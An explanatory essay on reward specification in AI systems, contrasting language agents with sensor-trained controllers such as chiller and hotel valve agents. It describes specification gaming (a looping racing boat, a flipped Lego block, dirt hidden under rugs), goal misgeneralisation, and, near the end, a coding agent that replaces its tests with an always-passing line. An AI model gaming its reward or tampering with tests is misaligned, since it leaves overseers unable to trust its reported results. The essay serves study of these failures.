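# Whether reward specification problems return for AI systems that cannot be given goals in words

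## Rewards, demonstrations and sentences as ways to give a machine a goal

Reward specification is the step in building an AI system where a designer turns a goal into something a learning algorithm can work towards. For a long time, designers did this by writing a formula or collecting examples. They can now also give many systems a goal in an ordinary sentence.

The operator of a cooling plant could ask a human engineer, or a language model with access to the controls, to keep the tenants comfortable, use as little electricity as possible, and go easy on the chillers. But many of the learning systems that control such plants take in only temperatures, flow rates and on/off flags. They have no language interface, meaning no channel through which a sentence could affect what they do. For these systems, the operator has to write a formula over sensor readings that expresses everything the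 sentence would have conveyed. Such formulas have a long record of going wrong. This problem seems to have eased for systems that can read, but it is an open question whether it remains in full for systems that cannot.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learning system called BCOOLER that controlled the chillers at a university campus and at a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes it took in 50 sensor measurements and sent back 12 settings, such as target water temperatures and which machines to run.

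Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves through trial and feedback. The system, in this case BCOOLER, is called an agent. It observes a situation and picks an action according to a rule called its policy. A reward function gives a number to each situation or action, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total over time. BCOOLER's reward was the negative of the energy the plant consumed in each five-minute step.

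"Over time" needs a definition, and the usual one is the return, a discounted sum of rewards:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast later rewards lose weight. In *From Data to Valves* (2026), Ali, Rehman and colleagues built a valve controller for hotels and set γ at 0.98 with five-minute steps. A reward an hour away then counts for about 78 percent of an immediate one, and a reward a day away for about 0.3 percent. Choosing γ is therefore part of specifying what the operator cares about. Luo and colleagues dropped the discount and averaged power over a fixed window, because building managers find a window easier to understand.

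A value function estimates the return that will follow from a given situation, or from a given action in that situation, under some policy. BCOOLER used one to choose its actions. At each step it generated up to 100,000 candidate actions, predicted the energy use of each, discarded those likely to break a constraint, and usually picked the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use. It used 9 percent less energy than the existing hand-written rules at one site and 13 percent less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats these results as good evidence, but only from two field experiments.

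Energy use was the easy part of the goal to specify. It is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants, and a poor one on its own, since an idle plant uses the least energy. The rest of what "run well" means had to be written as constraints, 59 on the agent's actions and 24 on the readings that followed. Luo and colleagues report that a facility manager could easily tell whether something was wrong in a given situation. Listing in advance everything that might be wrong, in mathematical form, was very hard, and managers had never needed to do it before. One temperature limit had to be written as nested minimums and maximums over six other quantities. Sometimes the constraints conflicted and left the agent with no permissible action. At other times they ruled out moves that the old controller made routinely.

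Those mistakes were fairly easy to catch, because the agent stopped or behaved more timidly than the system it replaced. A missing constraint is harder to notice, because the agent keeps running and the energy figures look excellent.

### Scoring well by the wrong route

The standard example of a missing condition comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe training an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game where players earn points by hitting targets along the course. They assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.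 OpenAI had used the game's own score rather than write a formula, and that score works well enough for people because they already know they are supposed to finish the race.

OpenAI proposed several remedies, including demonstrations, which are recorded examples of the wanted behaviour from which a system copies actions or infers a goal. Nearly every human player tries to finish the course, so a system that copied them would too. OpenAI also suggested training on many similar games and inferring a "common sense" reward from them, but warned that this inference could itself go wrong in a new game with higher stakes.

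Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, in *Specification gaming* (2020), gave the term its usual definition: behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. When the objective is a training reward, people also call this reward hacking, which later work defined formally. By 2020 they had collected around 60 cases. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. A fuller reward would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, conditions that are obvious once somebody has seen the failure.

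Krakovna and colleagues add that a slightly wrong reward may do no harm under a weak learning algorithm, which never finds the loophole, but a lot of harm under a strong one. They don't consider the ingenuity itself a defect, and they know of no objective test that separates welcome surprises from unwelcome ones. The same kind of search that flips a Lego block also produced move 37, which surprised expert Go players when the program AlphaGo played it. The collection shows that rewards can fail in many ways, but not how often they fail, because nobody kept a matching list of rewards that worked.

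*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) studies a small, controlled version of the problem. A simulated cleaning robot moves around a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. It can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and its sensor reads a covered square as clean. Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that used the bin averaged 23.9 on the sensor's score and delivered an average of 3.6 units of dirt, while the policy that used rugs averaged 24.0 and delivered none. Osei then trained an agent using only the sensor-based reward, plus hints to speed up exploration. It finished with a score of 23 and no deliveries. Osei built the sensor's flaw in on purpose and trained on a single layout, so the result doesn't show how often real sensors have such flaws. The comparison of the hand-written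 policies is more instructive, because anyone who looked only at the score would have had no reason to prefer the one that delivered dirt to the bin.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent can learn a different goal from the one intended even when its reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in computer-generated mazes and rewarded it for reaching the cheese, which was what they wanted. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved it to random places, the agent still navigated new mazes competently, but it went to the upper right corner and ignored the cheese.

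This is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent learns a goal that fits the training situations but differs from the intended one in new situations. It differs from incompetence, which would have left the agent blundering about or stuck. Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions: training must be varied enough for the agent to become skilled, and some proxy must correlate with the reward in training but not later. Neither condition is rare. Which proxy the agent learns then depends on what is easiest for the network to learn. In a second maze, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89 percent of the trials they counted. The reward had never separated colour from shape, so nothing in training determined which choice was right.

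More varied training helps. In CoinRun, a platform game where the coin always sat at the far right during training, the agent learned to run right and often skipped a coin placed elsewhere. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coin over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The maze agent kept heading for the corner until the cheese's position in training varied over quite a large area. The maze has since become a test case for remedies. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds it as "Cheese in the Corner", with a setting for how often the cheese is placed randomly.

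All of this requires somebody to guess which feature to vary. That is easy with cheese, but building records contain many quantities that move together for reasons nobody has listed. Ali and colleagues at first built a simulator from a building's own logs. For some units, it reproduced the pattern that hot rooms have open valves, which occurs because the existing controller opens valves in hot rooms, but it did not capture that opening a valve cools the room. This was a prediction error, not a misgeneralised goal, but the same sort of correlation can lead an agent to learn a wrong goal.

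In *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026), Steven Byrnes, who writes on the safety of brain-like AI, attributes specification gaming to a mismatch between what the designer wants and the reward function, and goal misgeneralisation to a mismatch between the reward function and the learned value function. This distinction is useful but slightly too simple, because the value function is not always a reliable sign of what an agent will pursue. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the network estimating value and the network choosing actions had learned different proxies.

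### How a language model comes to follow instructions

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, engineers train a network to predict the next token, a word or a fragment of one, in enormous amounts of text. The K2 Team, at a university in Abu Dhabi, reports in *K2-Horizon* (2026) that it trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific papers, much of it machine-generated. At this stage a model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B before any further training. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it supplies the name, then continues with fragments of news and calendar pages. Still, the training text contains a great deal about what people mean when they ask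 for a comfortable room or a finished race, and engineers did not have to write any of that as a formula.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then adjusts the predictor. In Lambert's outline, engineers first train the model to respond to requests. They collect human judgements about which of several answers is better, and fit a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is at best a proxy, as Lambert points out, and optimising too hard against it spoils the result, so training needs a restraint. The usual one is a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the behaviour of an earlier model. The quantity to maximise becomes

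score from the reward model − β × KL(new model ‖ earlier model)

where KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently the two models spread probability over possible answers, and β sets the price of moving. With a high β the model stays close to what it had already learned, most of it from text. With β at zero, nothing in the formula stops it from drifting to whatever answers the reward model happens to overrate.

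A newer kind of training uses tasks with automatic checks. The K2 Team trained separate copies of their largest model for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining questions the model cannot answer. Each copy acted in an environment such as a sandboxed computer or a simulated user, a verifier scored the outcome, and training favoured whatever succeeded. The team then merged the copies into one model and closed the remaining gaps with demonstrations. Their outline has no separate round of human comparisons, so the sequence of text, then feedback, then checked tasks is common but not fixed. A verifier that scores outcomes is a reward function in the ordinary sense. This bears on the claim by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini that agents with goals stored as sentences help to resolve reward misspecification.

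### Systems that learn from sensors

A sensor-trained system learns from measurements such as images, telemetry or physiological signals, with no human-written text. These systems differ in how they acquire a goal, if they acquire one.

Some systems only predict. Ali and colleagues' hotel installation includes a forecaster that estimates the temperature at each cooling unit five minutes ahead. When the next reading arrives, one small adjustment to the network reduces the squared difference between the forecast and the reading. Over eighteen months of data from one hotel, the average error was between 0.11 and 0.39 °C, depending on the type of unit. The forecaster has no goal in the operator's sense, because nothing in its training refers to comfort or cost. It becomes part of a system with a goal when someone uses its output to choose actions. Ali and colleagues have written one such connection,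 which replaces the fixed target in another component's reward with a temperature estimate from the forecasting service, but they left it switched off.

That other component is an agent trained on a reward. It sets the valves that let chilled water into each unit, and its reward is a written formula with four parts:

- a comfort penalty, which is zero while the temperature is within half a degree of target and reaches −1 at two degrees
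- a charge for energy use above a threshold
- a small charge for moving the valve
- a charge for holding the valve open

Comfort has a weight of 0.4 and energy 0.6, except in the small fan-coil units, where the energy term drops out. The formula also includes a bonus for consumption below the threshold. Ali and colleagues set that bonus to zero because a closed valve would otherwise earn reward while comfort collapsed, the same sort of loophole as in the lagoon example.

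Other loopholes may be open. The comfort penalty never goes below −1, so in any one step a room two degrees off target is penalized as heavily as a room six degrees off. It is unknown whether this would matter in a real hotel, because the agent has run only in shadow mode, in which the system logs its recommendations but never carries them out.

Another team with much the same aim wrote a quite different reward formula. In *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), a study of an Australian university's chillers, the agent receives a large negative reward until its action meets every hard constraint, and power consumption has the lowest priority. Results depend on which design is chosen, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, lists this sensitivity to reward design among the documented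 and unresolved problems of learned cooling control.

Other systems receive a goal state, an example of the wanted outcome, and act to bring it about. The simplest case in a cooling plant is a chiller's setpoint, which predates machine learning. The setpoint might be 42 °F for the water leaving the chiller, and a feedback loop keeps reducing the gap between that figure and the measured temperature. A learned planner can work toward a richer target, such as an image of a finished task. It may use a world model, a learned predictor of what will happen next, to search for actions that lead there. Rewards and goal states can also be combined. Most of BCOOLER's actions were setpoints, so an agent trained on a reward was setting goal states for simpler controllers. A setpoint is easy to state and hard to misread, but it covers very little, since a figure like 42 °F doesn't account for electricity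 use, wear, or whether anyone is in the building.

The worry about reward specification applies most directly to systems like the valve agent, where a person writes the reward and training optimizes for every part of it. It also applies to goal-state systems, since a target state can leave out as much as a reward formula can. It doesn't apply to a forecaster on its own, but it does once someone uses the forecasts to control a valve and has to decide what the valve should achieve.

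## The view that plain language did away with the difficulty

The most direct optimistic argument is that the Lego arm and the racing boat would have behaved well if their designers could have told them in a sentence what to do. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) makes this argument about systems it calls language agents. It says these systems avoid "reward misspecification", its term for the failures that others call specification gaming or reward hacking, because nobody encodes the agent's objective as a mathematical function.

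A language agent is an ordinary program built around a language model. The program keeps text files of sentences that serve as beliefs, desires, plans and observations. It prompts the model with some of those sentences to get a summary or a plan, then saves the output. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident starts with a short written biography. The program records what the resident sees, and the model rates the importance of each entry and drafts a daily plan from the important ones. One resident, Sam Moore, began a day with the goal of running in a local election, and by evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

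The goal of such an agent is a sentence in a file, for instance "Organize a Valentine's day party". Anyone can read or change it, and nobody has to train the agent by rewarding it for organizing parties.

### What the sentence supplies

In their 2017 Lego experiment, Popov and colleagues wrote a formula for the height of the red block's underside. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would instead tell a language agent, "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos." They expect the agent to stack the blocks, because a model such as GPT-4 distinguishes flipping one block over from putting it on top of another.

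The sentence is no more complete than the formula. Both leave out which way up the red block should be, that the blue one should stay where it is, and that the gripper should eventually let go. Under reinforcement learning, the agent got no reward for meeting conditions missing from the formula, but a language model can fill them in from the way people use the words "on top of". Similarly, a boat-racing agent given the instruction "Try to win the race" has no reason to circle in a lagoon, although the instruction doesn't forbid it.

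The maze with the yellow line shows a different benefit. Its training levels never separated colour from shape, so more levels of the same kind would not have shown the agent which of the two mattered. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that a designer can simply tell a language agent which one to care about, even if every line it has met so far was yellow.

Someone does have to think of saying those words. A language agent told only to "go to the yellow line" would find only a red line and a yellow gem in the test maze, and would have to guess or ask. Being able to ask is already an advantage, because the original maze agent had no way to report that its goal had become ambiguous.

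Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also discuss agents that confuse means with ends. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys, in levels with many chests and few keys. In levels with many keys and few chests, the agent went after keys as well as chests. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a language agent would stop collecting keys once it had one for each chest, because its file lists opening chests as the goal and its language model encodes what keys are for.

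These are predictions based on what GPT-4 evidently knew about bricks, races and keys. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini did not test a language agent on the arm or the maze. In later experiments, models gamed tasks that people set them in words.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also count it as a safety benefit that people, or a simpler AI system, can read the agent's plans and stop the bad ones. This works only if the written plan matches what the model is doing. They discuss a finding by Turpin and colleagues that two earlier models, given a biased prompt, sometimes wrote out reasoning that never mentioned the bias, but could not reproduce this result with GPT-4.

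They also consider a future model that has its own goals and plans a party that secretly serves those goals. They think this is unlikely, partly because nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent. That reply was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because developers now train models such as K2-Horizon directly as agents in sandboxed computers.

### From 10 percent to 0.05 percent

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then put numbers on the argument. They consider the risk that people lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean an agent that can form and carry out complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. They start from four probabilities that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published in 2021 and lower the first three. Each probability is conditional on AGI and on the steps before it.

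| Step | Carlsmith's value | Large reduction | Modest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI with an acceptably low chance of seeking power is much harder to build than equally capable AGI without that assurance | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some AGI systems meet inputs that cause them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
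| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Product of the four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim that language agents reduce the first and third probabilities "very substantially" and the second "moderately". In the large-reduction column, those phrases mean a tenfold cut and a halving, while in the modest column they mean a halving and a cut of a quarter. The two results differ by a factor of nearly 40 only because the phrases are read differently. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini admit that they find precise probabilities hard to assign and offer these only for concreteness. Their overall verbal estimate, a reduction of roughly one order of magnitude, falls between the two columns.

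The calculation takes Carlsmith's starting values as given and assumes that stating a goal in words "effectively eliminates" worries about both misspecified rewards and misgeneralised goals. It also includes a forecast that developers will deploy language agents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect this because such agents are more capable than their rivals and easier to use, and because companies and governments prefer systems whose reasons they can follow.

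The risk estimates depend heavily on the forecast of which design AGI will have. Suppose AGI of any design other than a language agent keeps the original 10 percent risk. Then even if language agents were perfectly safe, the overall risk could be 0.05 percent only if the chance of another design were no more than 1 in 200. For the milder figure of 1.9 percent, that chance could be as high as about 1 in 5.

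These percentages don't apply to a chiller or a valve, but the reasoning behind them matters for such machines. According to that reasoning, the improvement comes from the sentence and the model that interprets it, and a valve controller has neither.

### A model that can judge outcomes

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) makes a narrower claim, which doesn't depend on what kind of agent people build. It concerns what researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called value identification, which means specifying a function that gives the value of any outcome accurately enough that a machine could safely maximize the function. BCOOLER's engineers faced a small version of this problem when they wrote 83 constraints to express what "run well" meant.

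Barnett separates value identification from understanding. A system might understand well what people value and still be useless as a source of a value function, because it might lie or say nothing. Identification requires that someone can describe an outcome, ask whether it is good, and get a usable answer. Barnett thinks GPT-4 already did this "with fidelity approaching an average human", though only in text. He expected later models that also handle images to serve as an adequate value function that engineers could in principle connect to a machine.

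He contrasts this with the examples MIRI's writers had used. In an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a person wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a building but forgets to ask that she be alive and well, and a genie throws her out. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares used Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which fills a cauldron and keeps pouring until the room floods, and called it a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett did not expect AI systems in the near future to fail dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron.

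Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger reply that this misses their point. They say they never doubted that an advanced AI would know what people value, and that the hard part is getting it to pursue those things. Soares has written that most of the alignment problem is getting a powerful intelligence to pursue any chosen goal at all, and that comparatively little of it is choosing the goal.

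This reply is based on the argument that training corrects beliefs more reliably than it corrects goals. An AI with a faulty grasp of chemistry will do badly at chemistry, and probably at neighbouring subjects, so training it to perform well improves its beliefs generally. But an AI with a slightly wrong goal may perform just as well as one with the right goal. The complexity of human values adds to the problem, because all of that detail has to end up in the goal, however well the AI can describe it. Critics answer that designers choose the training signal and can penalize a wrong preference just as they penalize a wrong fact, which works as long as the designers can recognize the wrong preference.

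Barnett accepts the distinction and doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. He answers that MIRI's writers had presented both halves of the problem as hard. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". Barnett reads Bensinger's essay about a genie that knows what you want but doesn't care as describing a machine that maximizes its written objective too exactly. He argues that if one half proved easier than MIRI's writers expected, they should lower their estimate of how hard the whole problem is.

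Bensinger has conceded that he and Yudkowsky did not foresee AI handling language as well as GPT-4 does before it could match people at science in general. Barnett suspects that they expected machines to understand language only just before AGI, too late for anyone to use that understanding to specify goals. In 2010, Yudkowsky approvingly quoted a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English.

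A year after the essay, Barnett stood by it but regretted its careless wording. He restated his claim as one about behaviour, saying that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them, whereas the older thought experiments imagined machines that would follow a flawed goal to its literal extreme.

The argument about caring hardly applies to a controller like BCOOLER, which searches afresh for a high-scoring action at every step and so will pursue more or less whatever objective the engineers connect to it. (A trained policy such as the hotel valve agent is less straightforward, since it can learn a goal that differs from its reward.) BCOOLER's engineers lacked the objective function itself, which is the half of the problem that Barnett thinks language models have nearly solved. But his evidence concerns outcomes described in text, and someone or something must first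 turn a row of 50 sensor readings into such a description.

### Instructions and descriptions

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) uses a model based on mushroom picking to work out when it is more useful to tell a system what to do and when to tell it what matters.

A guide advises a tourist who will visit one or more patches of mushrooms. There are nine kinds, which differ in colour and pattern, and each feature has a value that the guide knows and the tourist doesn't. A mushroom's worth is the sum of the values of its features. The guide can give an instruction, which names a mushroom to pick, or a description, which gives the value of one feature, such as "blue is worth −2". The guide sees only the first patch and speaks only once. The number of patches the tourist will visit is the horizon, H, and the usefulness of a message is

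U = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future

where U_present is the reward the tourist can expect in the first patch after hearing the message, and U_future is the average expected reward in a patch the guide can't see. With a single patch, only the present counts. With four patches, the unseen ones make up three quarters of the total.

When H is 1, instructions work better than descriptions. In the simulations they reached the highest possible average reward, because the guide could name the best mushroom in view. But instructions generalize badly. If the next patch doesn't contain the named mushroom, a tourist who takes the instruction literally picks at random, whereas a warning about blue mushrooms applies wherever there are blue mushrooms. As H increases, the simulated guide switches to descriptions, and eventually describes a feature that is irrelevant to the first patch but matters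 most in the others.

Real people did much the same. Sumers and colleagues had 99 participants play the guide and choose messages from menus. The participants preferred instructions for a single patch and descriptions for two or four.

The researchers also modelled listeners who look for the intention behind a message. Such a listener uses Bayes' rule to work out which feature values would have made this message the best one to send:

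P(values | message) ∝ P(message | values) × P(values)

The left side is how likely a set of values is, given the message. The right side multiplies how likely a helpful guide with those values was to send the message by how likely the values were beforehand. One version of this listener also had to infer how many patches the guide had in mind. Using the participants' messages, it earned an average of 0.94 per future patch, compared with 0.79 for a literal listener. Listeners that assumed a fixed number of patches earned less than 0.94, averaging 0.83 when they assumed one and 0.91 when they assumed four. So a listener benefits from inferring more than the literal meaning, but benefits less when it is wrong about what the speaker was trying to do.

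A cooling controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, most of them in conditions nobody has looked at. By the logic of the mushroom model, an operator should therefore describe what matters ("go easy on the chillers") instead of issuing commands ("start the second chiller"). But the model is very simple. It includes no multi-step planning or conversation, and Sumers and colleagues assume that speaker and listener already agree on what each word, such as "blue", refers to. For a system that has only ever received flow rates and temperatures, most of the work would be establishing what the words refer to.

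### Where the unsaid part comes from

All of these arguments assume that a short sentence is enough when the model interpreting it has learned from human text and can fill in what the speaker left out. The Lego instruction works because the model has learned what "on top of" involves. Barnett's value function works because GPT-4 has learned from a vast amount of human writing about what people like and dislike.

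*Alignment is proven tractable* (2026), an essay that restates the optimistic view, explains how a model gets this knowledge. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that a programmer who wanted an AI to promote happiness would have to define happiness, ultimately in terms of mathematical operators and memory addresses. Nobody produced such a definition. A language model instead learns what the word means from the many ways people use it.

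This knowledge isn't enough on its own. The essay cites InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Human judges preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The larger model had presumably learned at least as much about what people mean, but OpenAI hadn't trained it to act on requests.

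In a discussion under *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, a post about two papers for a January 2026 conference, one participant suggested that human values might be large and complicated yet almost entirely deducible from a model's training text. Designers would then need to give the trained model only a short pointer to them. The objection was that a pointer can be short only because pretraining has already narrowed down the possibilities, so the information still has to come from somewhere. The reply was that this is true, but that some information is much easier to supply than the rest. Thirty trillion tokens of text amount to about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store. At the same rate, an instruction of a dozen words comes to a few hundred bits.

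The makers of a language model train it on all that text whether or not anyone ever asks it to stack bricks. The makers of a valve controller don't get the same benefit. They could turn "keep the guests comfortable" into numbers and feed them to the controller, but nothing in its training would connect those numbers with anything else. The hotel forecaster learned from temperature records, which contain nothing about guests preferring to be slightly warm rather than kept awake by a valve.

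Language agents can also lack background knowledge they need. A reader of the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper asked what would happen if the world changed and the language model lacked a concept it needed. The reader thought it would be too slow to wait for people to invent the concept and write enough about it to retrain the model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also include situations unfamiliar to humans among their closing concerns, since language models learn from data that humans produce.

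### Restatements since 2023, and a concession

Kirk-Giannini has since restated the claim in answer to Yum, who argued in 2024 that making AI systems easier to align could do more harm than good, because malicious people could then use them more easily. Kirk-Giannini shares many of Yum's concerns but replies that the original claim was only about people losing control of AGI.

*Alignment is proven tractable* argues that before about 2022 nobody could convey an intention to a computer in any general way, and that now people can. It calls the problem tractable rather than solved because users can trick models out of their values, models sometimes abandon them unprompted, and a model with little long-term memory only has to behave well for the length of a conversation. The essay also says that language models have fairly human-like values because they learn from human language, and it expects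 less human-like values in a system that developers optimize for objectives not directly related to people. A controller trained on energy readings is one such system.

Carlsmith, whose figures Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini used, now sees testing as the central problem. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), he argues that nobody can safely check whether an AI would reject a real opportunity to take control. In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he argues that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. If he is right, instructions can be useful even if a system doesn't care about human values, but the system must be able to take them.

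Some researchers have become much more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. David Dalrymple, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment research makes no further progress. The article disagrees with the more confident of these assessments. These changes of mind show how experts interpret the behaviour of language models, but provide very little evidence about systems without language.

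In their 2023 paper, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect language agents to reason well in words, but already concede that these agents may struggle with tasks that take know-how or experimentation. If reinforcement learners turn out to be better at those tasks, investment will flow to them. Running a cooling plant from its sensor readings looks like one of these tasks.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest a hybrid in response, in which a language agent plans and hands narrow tasks to modules trained by reinforcement learning. Each module would still need a reward. They also describe a future they consider much less safe, in which descendants of Gato, a DeepMind network trained on text, images and games, manipulate physical objects without first stating their plans in words. The valve agent already works without stating plans in words, though so far only in shadow mode.

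## The view that the difficulty returns when rewards are written in code

Steven Byrnes expects the most capable future AI systems to learn from a reward function, as the hotel valve agent did, and not mainly from human text. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he accepts that today's language models mostly behave well, and quotes Barnett as a polite example of people who now find stories about literal-minded genies quaint. But he thinks the failures in those stories "will come roaring back as a serious and unsolved problem" in the next kind of AI.

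Byrnes calls that next kind brain-like AGI. Nobody has invented it yet, but it would use the same algorithmic tricks as the human brain and do what people can do, such as develop new science or carry out a large project. He classes it as actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. A model-based agent predicts the consequences of its options before it acts. The critic, a learned value function, scores those options, and the actor learns to choose among them. Byrnes thinks the safety problems of brain-like AGI would resemble those of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games and video games, more than those of a language model.

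### Four premises

Byrnes doesn't number the steps of his argument, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Today's language models get most of their competence from imitating human text.
2. RLHF only selects among behaviours that this imitation has already produced.
3. An agent that doesn't learn by imitation gets its whole behaviour from reward.
4. The reward function is code, and training shapes the agent to fit the code, whatever its author meant.

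An agent whose reward is written in code will exploit any gap between the code and the intention, and it has no background of human habits to fill that gap.

Premise 1 depends on an unusual feature of pretraining. When the next letter in the training text is "a", training makes the network more likely to output "a" in that context, so it turns an observation directly into a behaviour. When a person hears a word, they get better at predicting speech, but saying the word requires separate commands to the mouth and a motive for giving them. You may try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, but you may be less likely to try it if you despise them.

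Byrnes then asks why a system produced any given piece of skilful output. For a language model, he attributes "99%" of the explanation to the fact that a human would have produced it in similar circumstances, and the other 1 percent to later training. The 99 percent is an illustration, not a measurement. He supports it with a "somewhat-made-up example" about the chance that a model correctly answers a request for a difficult proof.

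| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof (Byrnes's guess) | Improvement over the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 10⁴⁷ times |
| After RLHF or a similar method | 1% | 10 times |
| After reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks | 30% | 30 times |

Pretraining supplies 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten by which the success rate improves, or 95 percent. That share depends on the starting figure of 10⁻⁵⁰. A random network's chance of hitting on a proof several hundred tokens long would be far lower, which would push the share towards 100 percent. On these numbers, however, the later stages supply the whole improvement from 0.1 percent to 30 percent, and a mathematician would find the model nearly useless at the first rate but not at the second. Byrnes mentions a paper that measured the effect of the last stage, but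 he isn't sure how far to trust it.

He also argues from how much each stage changes the network. RLHF uses much less computing power than pretraining and often includes a KL penalty. Training on checked tasks uses more, but he believes that most of it goes into generating attempts and that the network's weights are updated relatively few times. He allows that this might change if developers scale up such training, and says he would then worry more about language models. Byrnes still held the premise in July 2026, when he published the post *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*.

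For premise 2, Byrnes offers a picture that he calls oversimplified. In it, a pretrained model has some friendly behaviour that stays friendly when circumstances change, a little that would turn into betrayal given the chance, and a lot of behaviour that is incoherent or bad-tempered. RLHF removes most of the incoherence and bad temper but doesn't change the ratio of lasting friendliness to treachery, because a judge can't tell the two apart until the betrayal happens. Byrnes thinks this ratio is favourable only because friendly behaviour in human writing seldom turns into callous backstabbing. He expects training on checked tasks to make the ratio worse, because it selects for success by any means.

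One commenter on a later post of his accepted much of this but interpreted it differently. The commenter argued that if pretraining supplies only potential behaviours, then a model's safety depends mostly on the step that selects among them, so the reward matters a great deal even in language models.

Premise 3 is about what an agent learns from watching people. Byrnes imagines someone with no social instincts watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. The observer learns that queuing leads to ice cream and that nobody minds. This doesn't make the observer want to queue unless they already wanted ice cream. Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI would treat everything people say and write as information of this kind. It could understand an instruction and still have no reason to follow it. It would lack imitation, and a language interface alone would not supply it.

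*We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), a short pitch by Byrnes for a general audience, shows how much the reward matters with the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games through reinforcement learning. With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, AlphaZero gets better and better at winning. If a programmer swaps the signs, the same training makes it better at losing, which in a game like Reversi amounts to mastering a different game. Byrnes also complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably devote a few paragraphs to what the reward should be and the rest to how to maximize it.

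That leaves premise 4. A programmer writes the reward "in Python (or whatever), not in natural language", and training depends on what the code computes. Besides the CoastRunners boat, Byrnes mentions a reward that gives a coding agent points for passing a set of tests. The agent can get all the points by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success.

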